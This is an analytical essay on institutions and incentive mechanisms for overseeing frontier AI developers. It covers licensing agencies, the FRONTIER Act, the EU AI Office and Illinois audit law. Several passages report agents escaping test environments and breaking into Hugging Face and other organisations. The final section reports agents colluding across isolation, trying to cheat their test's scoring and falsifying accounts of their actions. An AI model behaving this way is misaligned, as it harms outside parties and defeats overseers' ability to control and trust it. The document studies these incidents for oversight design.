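# Institutions and Incentive Mechanisms in the Oversight of Advanced AI

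## What AI oversight must do and two ways to secure it

Oversight of advanced AI means checking whether frontier developers keep the risks of their systems within limits that society accepts, and making them change course when they do not. Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. An oversight body is any organisation that checks a developer, whether a government agency, an audit firm, a private verifier or the company's own board.

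Broadly, there are two ways to secure oversight. A society can set up a standing body with the power to investigate, judge and give orders, much as aviation authorities do for aircraft. Or it can write rules that make it in developers' own interest to be careful, and leave them to act on that interest. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about much, but they start from the same problem.

### The problem in its simplest form

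Suppose a company has just finished training a model, and its staff have test results that nobody outside has seen. Releasing the model now would earn money and keep the company ahead of its rivals, but if it spends two more months on tests, a rival may launch first. If a criminal later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients will bear much of the loss.

If outsiders knew what an AI company knows, they could forbid its dangerous releases. If delaying a release had no downside for the company, it would have little reason to hurry. If the company had to pay for every loss it caused, and could afford to, financial self-interest would lead it to take many of the precautions a regulator would require.

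*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments and the public know little about frontier models beyond what AI companies have chosen to disclose. In its comparison, a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and predict its behaviour from published science. Nobody outside the companies can do this with a frontier model, because the companies keep their methods secret and university researchers cannot rebuild the largest models.

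A developer that delays a model to make it safer can also lose ground to competitors. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

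Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a transaction an external harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this harm with one developer that sells to many households. A household can avoid the harm a product does to its buyers by not buying it, but it is still exposed to harm from other people's use, and that harm grows with the number of users. The developer takes only part of this external harm into account, so its decisions about testing and release differ from those that would be best for society. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic about risk than everyone else, which is plausible given that they chose to build the technology. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives a real example of external harm, in which unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a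 model-sharing platform that had no part in developing them.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines the regulator's target as a market in which non-compliant providers stay out and compliant ones stay in. Blocking every release would therefore be a failure. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Fryer writes that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that gave more meritocratic results than human judgment alone, because the legal exposure was not worth it. This is one adviser's account of unnamed firms, and hiring software is very different from a frontier model. But because nobody files a complaint about a product that never appeared, an overseer can easily cause this kind of loss without noticing.

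### Hidden information and hidden action

Outsiders lack two kinds of information, and each calls for a different remedy. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), gives the standard definitions. Hidden information is what people know that others can hardly observe, and adverse selection is the problem of getting them to share it honestly. Hidden action is what people do, or how hard they try, when others can hardly monitor them, and moral hazard is the problem of getting them to act as agreed.

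In AI, the main hidden information is how risky a model is. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Her readers know this because people close to the internal debates talked to her.

The main hidden action is how much care the developer takes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a system to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developers put in place and how they test them. An outsider can see the finished product, but not whether the safety team had two months or two days, or whether managers overruled it.

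Asking people for information that only they have does not ensure a truthful answer, because the answer affects what happens to them. Myerson illustrates this with a sale. The seller values an object at either $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at either $20 or $100, with even odds in each case, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. If a seller whose true value is $0 admits it, the price will be $10 or $50 with equal chance, so he expects to gain $30. If he claims $80, he loses the sale half the time but gets $90 the other half, so he expects to gain $45 and does better by lying. A rule is incentive-compatible when each party does best for itself by telling the truth or doing what the rule asks, so the mediator's rule does not qualify. A developer that must postpone its launch if it reports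 a dangerous model has a similar incentive to lie.

Hidden action poses a different problem, because careless and careful companies can end up with the same results. A company may suffer a break-in despite good safeguards, or avoid one by luck. The usual remedy is to make money or permission depend on something that care makes more likely, such as passing an inspection.

Some of the risk is also unknown to the developer. Hadfield stresses that scientists do not understand why these models work or which capabilities will emerge as they grow. Reporting rules cannot reveal what nobody knows, so overseers sometimes have to order or pay for the tests that would find it out.

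### Where judgment lies

The institutional approach relies on the judgment of a standing body. For example, an agency might read a developer's test results, ask for more, interview staff and then decide about that particular model. Because it judges each model individually, the agency can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the law, but a developer cannot know in advance exactly what evidence will satisfy the agency.

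The mechanism-based approach puts judgment into a rule written before any case arises. The rule ties payoffs to conduct or evidence so that self-interested developers choose what the rule-maker wants. Singh and colleagues describe a pure version, in which the regulator posts a set of licences and providers pay a fixed fee to enter the market. Each licence states the highest price a provider may charge for its service under every possible test result.

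Suppose, for illustration, that the fee is $10 million, and a licence lets the provider earn $30 million if it passes the test and nothing if it fails. A provider that thinks it has a 90% chance of passing expects to earn $27 million, so it enters. One that thinks it has a 20% chance expects to earn $6 million, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. The regulator doesn't need to know how likely each provider is to pass. But the design depends on providers making this calculation, because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the licence doesn't physically stop anyone.

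This approach still relies on judgment, but people exercise it earlier, when they choose the test, the fee and the pass mark. If the test measures the wrong thing, the rule will reward the wrong thing every time.

### A difference of degree

Many economists would not draw a sharp line between the two approaches. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design theory, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (*Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, 2007, a popular account of the Nobel Prize he shared). This definition is broad enough to include auctions, votes, and agencies that receive applications and issue permits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) therefore presents the theory as a single framework for free markets, regulated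 markets and the inner workings of firms.

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, uses "institution" for the rules of the game and calls organisations "artificial players". A licensing agency is then another player that can make its own moves. He also insists that because players can make moves that the rules forbid, somebody has to gather information, verify claims and collect money. Governments typically create special agencies for that. A schedule of penalties for AI developers, for example, would need inspectors to find out whether a test result was genuine.

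Guerreiro and colleagues looked for the best policy when a developer's beliefs about risk are private, and arrived at something close to a licensing agency, although one whose goals match society's exactly. A tax equal to the harm fails in their model because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases anyway, and a regulator could correct for the optimism only if it knew how large it was. The policy that succeeds has the regulator make two decisions. It first permits release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After seeing the trial results, it permits wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

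The two approaches are therefore opposite ends of a scale that measures how much someone still has to decide about each developer or model.

| Arrangement | Settled in advance | Left to judgment in each case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing agency | The agency's powers and aims | Whether this model may go ahead, and on what conditions |
| Audit | The standard that the auditor applies | Whether the evidence meets the standard |
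| Private verifier | The safety outcomes that government wants, and the terms of the verifier's licence | Which methods to use, and whether the developer achieves the outcomes |
| Insurance | Which losses the policy covers, and up to what sum | What premium the developer's risk deserves |
| Penalty schedule | The price of each breach or test result | Whether the breach happened |

The order of the middle rows is arguable. A private verifier, or independent verification organisation, is a private body that government licenses to assess whether developers meet publicly set safety outcomes. It may devise its own tests, which gives it more discretion than an auditor with a tight checklist, but it is nearer the incentive end because it relies more on payoffs, at least in the version that *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes. In that version, developers must buy oversight from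 competing private regulators, which government licenses and audits. The paper places this scheme between government regulation and industry self-regulation. That is a separate scale, from public to private control, and an arrangement's position on one scale does not determine its position on the other.

Some recent writing uses "institutional" for what this section calls a mechanism. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes sanctions on AI agents (systems that act with little human intervention) large enough that an agent never gains by breaking a rule, and it describes the task as mechanism design. The companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), treats safety as a "governance/mechanism-design problem" for groups of agents, and *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) uses the word the same way. These papers focus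 on restraining the software, whereas most of the debate about oversight concerns the company that makes it.

### Competition, capture and five tests

Two pressures, competition and capture, affect every row of the table. Developers compete for customers, investment and the lead, while countries or states compete to host them. Capture means that an oversight body or rule serves those it should restrain, or some other narrow interest. An agency can be captured one decision at a time. A payoff rule leaves fewer decisions to lobby over, but the companies may have helped write it. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* argues more generally that an efficient institution may not be the one chosen, because the choice is likely to reflect the designer's interests. The regulatory-markets proposal is a mild example of designers' ties to the industry, since its co-author Jack Clark works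 at Anthropic, though that does not make it a bad proposal.

Five tests follow from all this, and they apply to any arrangement on the scale.

Oversight arrangements differ in how much information the overseer needs. The tax in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues requires the overseer to know what developers privately believe, while staged approval requires only trial results. An arrangement that relies on information no overseer can get will not work in practice.

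Competition also affects which precautions a developer will accept. A developer may accept a costly precaution if its rivals must take it too, but refuse to take it alone. Competition can also impede the flow of information to regulators. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their paper, summarise work by Callander and Li in which firms understand a technology better than the regulator does, and more competition among them makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them.

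The third test is resistance to capture, which often conflicts with the others. An agency with discretion can respond to problems nobody foresaw, but lobbyists can also press it to use that discretion in their clients' favor.

Accountability, the fourth, concerns who can correct or remove the overseer. Hadfield and Clark argue that many choices about AI are value judgments, such as how much risk to people's health a gain in efficiency justifies, and that democracies settle these through legal and political processes that are ultimately accountable to citizens. They see a "democratic deficit" wherever industry writes the standards. A formula raises a similar problem, because voters who can dismiss a minister may struggle to find out who set a pass mark.

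The last test of oversight is how well it handles rare catastrophes, where there is little experience to learn from. Suppose one developer runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and another runs a 1-in-100 chance. The first has about a 98% chance of a clean record after twenty years, and the second has about an 82% chance. A payoff based on that record would therefore usually be the same for both. A fine or damages award also cannot take more from a company than the company owns. Insurers specialize in pricing risk, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major ones have moved to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. A standing agency has no more catastrophes to learn from than an insurer does, but it can order tests and study near misses if it has staff who can understand them.

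## Public regulators with authority over AI developers

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A year earlier, it would have been hard to write a contract or a scale of fines that specified these events and the right response to each. Someone had to find out what had happened, work out whether the test set-up or the models were at fault, and decide whether the work could continue. By default, the developer makes these decisions about its own product.

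No rule about frontier AI will cover everything that might happen. The strongest argument for a public regulator is that someone other than the developer should be able to make the decisions the rules leave open. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics partly for showing how much depends on who has the right to decide in the situations a contract doesn't cover.

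The other argument for giving regulators this authority is that they can act before harm occurs. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage in the next month, a month's pause would cost its developer $2 billion, and the developer has $20 billion in assets. Continuing has an expected cost to society of $5 billion, but the developer's expected cost is at most $1 billion because it can't pay out more than it owns. A purely self-interested developer would therefore continue, even if it were certain to be sued for any damage. An official with the power to order a pause can do so even when the developer would lose money by it. The main difficulty is knowing whether the 5% estimate is roughly right.

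### From mandate to appeal

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American attempt to write a regulator's authority over AI developers into law, and it covers every stage of the regulator's work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

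**Mandate.** A mandate defines whom the regulator oversees and which risks it addresses. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for "large" and "very large" developers. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

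The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

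The emergency power depends on this definition, which sets a high threshold. The Hugging Face break-in probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so officials who wanted to act on it would have had to argue that the same model could soon do something much worse. Officials can presumably foresee more on the day they act than Congress could when it wrote the law, so the word "foreseeable" limits the power less than it seems to in the cases where the argument for a regulator is strongest.

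A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers must also send a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters a good deal if the most capable models are unreleased.

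Members of the public and employees can also report incidents. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill drops an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so employees who report may lose their jobs for it. This looks like a serious gap, because employees see much that outsiders can't.

**Rulemaking.** The bill leaves the details to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, this official must set rules for licensing private verifiers, criteria for when a change to a model is substantial, and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which are their written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must publish each rule in draft and take comments before it takes effect.

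The Under Secretary may also raise the computing threshold, but not lower it. This is odd because the bill tells the official to account for efficiency gains, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If a developer could train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations in 2028, the office couldn't cover that model without a new act of Congress.

**Inspection.** Private parties do most of the inspecting. Large developers hire an auditor every year, and very large ones retain a licensed verifier. The Under Secretary may demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after an incident, and may read the verifier's unredacted report and supporting material. But no official has the right to enter a laboratory or test a model, so the government would usually base its decisions on others' findings.

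The Secretary of Commerce may issue an order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before finding that a model presents such a risk, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
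| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with its factual basis and main reasons, while a provisional order is in force |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| What the developer can do | Fix the problem and be heard beforehand, unless the risk is too urgent; then ask for an expedited hearing | Apply for the order to be lifted, or sue |
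| Review by a court | Only on constitutional grounds until a final order exists | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |

An order can be narrow, for example barring certain users or permitting a model's use only while a named safeguard is in place. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, so a developer cannot escape the order by making a near-copy.

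The timetable is tight for both sides. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, so the decision could come as late as April 10. The provisional order expires on April 15, which may leave the Secretary only five days to issue a final one. If the Secretary issues no final order by then, the restrictions end, and a new provisional order against the same conduct requires materially different facts.

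One clause requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has already published methods that bear on the question. Perversely, a department with no such published methods can skip the assessment.

Violating an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The fine is up to $1 million a day for breaching the reporting rules and $10,000 a day for failing to register. A developer just large enough to count as very large spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the top fine would roughly double its daily spending. A company several times that size might pay the fine rather than comply, at least for a few weeks. The criminal penalty is harder to accept, because anyone who willfully violates an order risks up to ten years in prison.

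**Appeal.** At the expedited hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. Once the order is final, a court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge therefore considers whether the Secretary had sound reasons rather than whether the judge would have made the same decision. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

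A developer could thus be shut down for 45 days before a judge reviewed the evidence, which is a long time in a race as close as the one Amodei describes. This seems a reasonable tradeoff if the danger is imminent. The expiry dates limit the damage from a mistaken order, though the Secretary can renew a final order any number of times. The bill also bars the rest of the federal government, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

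### What regulators can do now

American developers are already subject to state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's law adds an audit requirement. These laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither California's nor New York's gives officials a power comparable to the emergency order. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at all three laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's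 office.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category begins at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Such differences are common, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

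The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed a week later that it had written to more than thirty providers. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Providers can be fined for misleading answers.

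OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is probably the best evidence so far for the institutional approach, because the companies had chosen what to disclose and the Office had the legal power to request more.

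It is less clear what the Office can do with the answers. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models a provider places on the European market, whereas the break-ins happened during testing. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering development and internal use. The Office's publicly known enforcement against these developers has so far been limited to requests for information, the mildest of its powers.

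Britain and the United States have government institutes that test AI models but cannot block their release. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Their technical staff check models for dangerous abilities, usually under agreements with the developers. The institutes are closer to expert advisers than to regulators, although a regulator would need similar staff.

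CAISI doesn't yet have a firm legal basis. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write it into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's text calls for a qualified director within three months of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). Another proposal would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that CAISI still couldn't block a release under this proposal, and that developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

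The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, relies on its decades-old power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A broadly worded law has let the FTC question developers about events its drafters never imagined, which supports the argument from incomplete rules. The law's remedies fit the problem less well, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and consumer law concerns buyers more than bystanders like Hugging Face.

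### Where to put the power to stop a model

Another bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the authority to the Department of Homeland Security instead. The department could order emergency action against a dangerous system in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The bill would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act has no such explicit requirement. It should, because an order to shut down a model achieves little if the developer can't reliably carry it out.

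Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalties are higher, at $1 million for reporting failures and $10 million for violating an emergency order.

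Much depends on which department holds the power. The Department of Commerce exists largely to promote American business, so its secretary may hesitate to order a shutdown that would hurt an important company. The Department of Homeland Security has no such role, but its officials might treat every AI problem as a cyberattack. A board would spread the decision among several people, which would make one bad appointment less damaging but would probably slow an emergency order.

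The FRONTIER Act could still change. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI models and was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Whether a regulator can keep up

The usual objection to public regulation of AI developers is that governments can't hire people who understand the technology. The standard American federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay good researchers several times that. In Europe, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each of the more than thirty providers under questioning.

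A regulator with too few experts may miss a real danger because nobody on its staff can tell that a developer's test was too easy. This is more likely when the developer produces most of the evidence. The regulator may also halt a harmless model because a test result alarms officials who can't interpret it, which is more likely when politicians are under pressure after an incident.

The FRONTIER Act gives its proposed regulator little institutional support. The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers, review the incident reports and advise on emergency orders. Yet the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, which provides only that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the official. The bill does not set up an office, authorise money for one or give it special hiring powers. The fees it allows may cover only the cost of the developer registry, which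 is a small part of the Under Secretary's job.

An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, made better provision for this work. It gave much of the work to CAISI, authorised $100 million a year for three years, and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal scale. The draft was also much broader, covering subjects from workforce development to international standards, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Congress could fund the later bill's office through a separate law, and bills often change before they pass. But if the later bill passed unchanged, a new official would have 180 days to recruit a staff and finish three complicated sets of rules.

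Special hiring powers would narrow the pay gap with developers but can't close it. A government can still attract some good people without matching a developer's best offer, since some will accept less money for public work or for access to every company's models. It also doesn't need very many people. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and suggests that at this scale government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Cost is a weak reason to leave the regulator unstaffed, because the $100 million a year in the June draft is about 3% of what a single developer at the "very large" threshold spends on AI annually.

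A regulator should start building capacity before it receives its powers, because building capacity takes time. It can test models, learn how developers work and train its staff years before it has to decide anything, as the British and American institutes have been doing. The White House took a small step in this direction in June 2026 with an executive order that directed several agencies to set up classified tests of advanced models' cyber abilities and the federal personnel office to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, both by August 1, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The FRONTIER Act wrongly puts the powers first. Its emergency power has no delayed start date, so the Secretary could halt a model the day after the bill became law, months before the Under Secretary had to publish any rules.

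Keeping up with AI developers is a harder problem for regulators than money. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its framework rules at least once a year, but a developer may release several models in that time. Supporters of regulation can reply that only the detailed rules become outdated quickly. The power to question developers or suspend a model doesn't need rewriting when the technology changes, and the AI Office sent its first requests within weeks of the summer's break-ins.

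Automation might also shorten regulators' routine work. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to supply parts of their transparency reports in machine-readable form to make their claims easier to check. Software could compare those claims with test logs, flag missing evidence and track changes between versions, leaving staff more time for cases that need judgment. But a regulator that uses AI to read developers' reports will probably be using a model made by one of those developers. It would need to test the model on reports with known faults before relying on it, which again requires people who know what to look for.

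## Independent audits and the question of who pays the auditor

A government that can't hire enough AI experts can require developers to let in outside experts. In an audit, an independent party compares what an organisation does with a stated standard and gives an opinion on how well the two match. Accountants audit the books of public companies every year. Nobody yet examines frontier developers as thoroughly, although outsiders test some of their models.

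A test can show that a model helps people write malicious code, but not whether the developer tested the version it later released, whether an employee could steal the weights, or whether a manager overruled the safety team.

| | Testing a model | Auditing a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One model's abilities or safeguards | Also security, internal use of models and how managers decide |
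| Access | Often just the model | Internal records, staff interviews and sometimes the model's internals |
| Standard | None needed, since the result is a measurement | A law, industry practice or the developer's own framework |
| Evidence | Results of the tester's own runs | The developer's records, plus tests and interviews to check them |
| Opinion | What the model did under certain conditions | Whether the developer met the standard |
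| Publication | Often a passage in the developer's own report | A report by the auditor, usually with redactions |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for such audits. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes frontier AI auditing. Some of his co-authors work at organisations that already assess models, so they would gain from a bigger market for audits. They also know better than most how little access assessors get.

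One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. It places today's best practice at the first level and calls for the leading developers to reach the second soon. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so even a careful auditor still has to take some important things on trust.

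Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems, so they want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident.

### Following a framework and having a good one

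Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a biological-weapons test before each release and forbids the release of any model that scores above 80%. A new model scores 72% and the developer releases it. An auditor can check whether staff tested the right version, tried hard enough to bring out its abilities and reported the true score. If they did, the developer followed its framework. But if a model that scores 60% can already guide a novice through the dangerous steps, the framework is inadequate and the clean audit is falsely reassuring.

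An auditor needs a standard that the developer didn't write in order to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. They acknowledge that such standards must exist first, and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. For example, it is almost impossible for a company to breach a framework that promises only reasonable precautions.

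### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must commission an audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

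The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework and follows it. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights. But the developer picks the thresholds, and an auditor who thinks they are far too high has no duty to say so. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power, so a weak control can appear in the report before it causes a breach.

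On a literal reading, the audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and related disclosures. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in another section. A developer could therefore hide an incident from the state and still pass its audit, unless its framework also promised to report such incidents.

The Act's two main rules on independence are that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor charges $3 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years. A harsh first report puts $12 million of future fees at risk, even though no payment depends on a result.

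The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, doesn't set up a licensing scheme for auditors, and has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but standards like those in accounting mostly don't exist yet for frontier AI safety audits.

Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may make them read it on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits help protect secrets but make it harder to check the auditor's work afterwards.

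The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify each redaction.

State officials can also ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions", so the Act gives them no express right to the full version. This is odd, because another clause exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general might get one through a lawsuit, but the grounds for suing could be in the redacted passages. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Under Secretary could read a verifier's unredacted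 report.

A partial remedy already exists. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois could require every auditor to review redactions in this way.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to commission an audit and failing to follow the framework, so an auditor who reports a serious deviation creates evidence against the client. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Developers probably have more to fear from customers who read a bad report, so it matters more who chooses the auditor.

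### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In August 2026, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had asked for the analysis, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). The company supplied about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including their raw written reasoning.

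Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, whereas people had earlier believed that one or two were responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was automatically scored so that they could cheat on it.

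Nobody could have learned this by testing OpenAI's public products. The evidence was in internal logs, and most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not released.

In more than 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the account of their own actions. The trials were small, the investigators easily noticed the falsifications, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scoring software rather than people. Still, auditors usually treat a company's logs as evidence, so when they audit an AI developer, they may need logs that its models can't alter.

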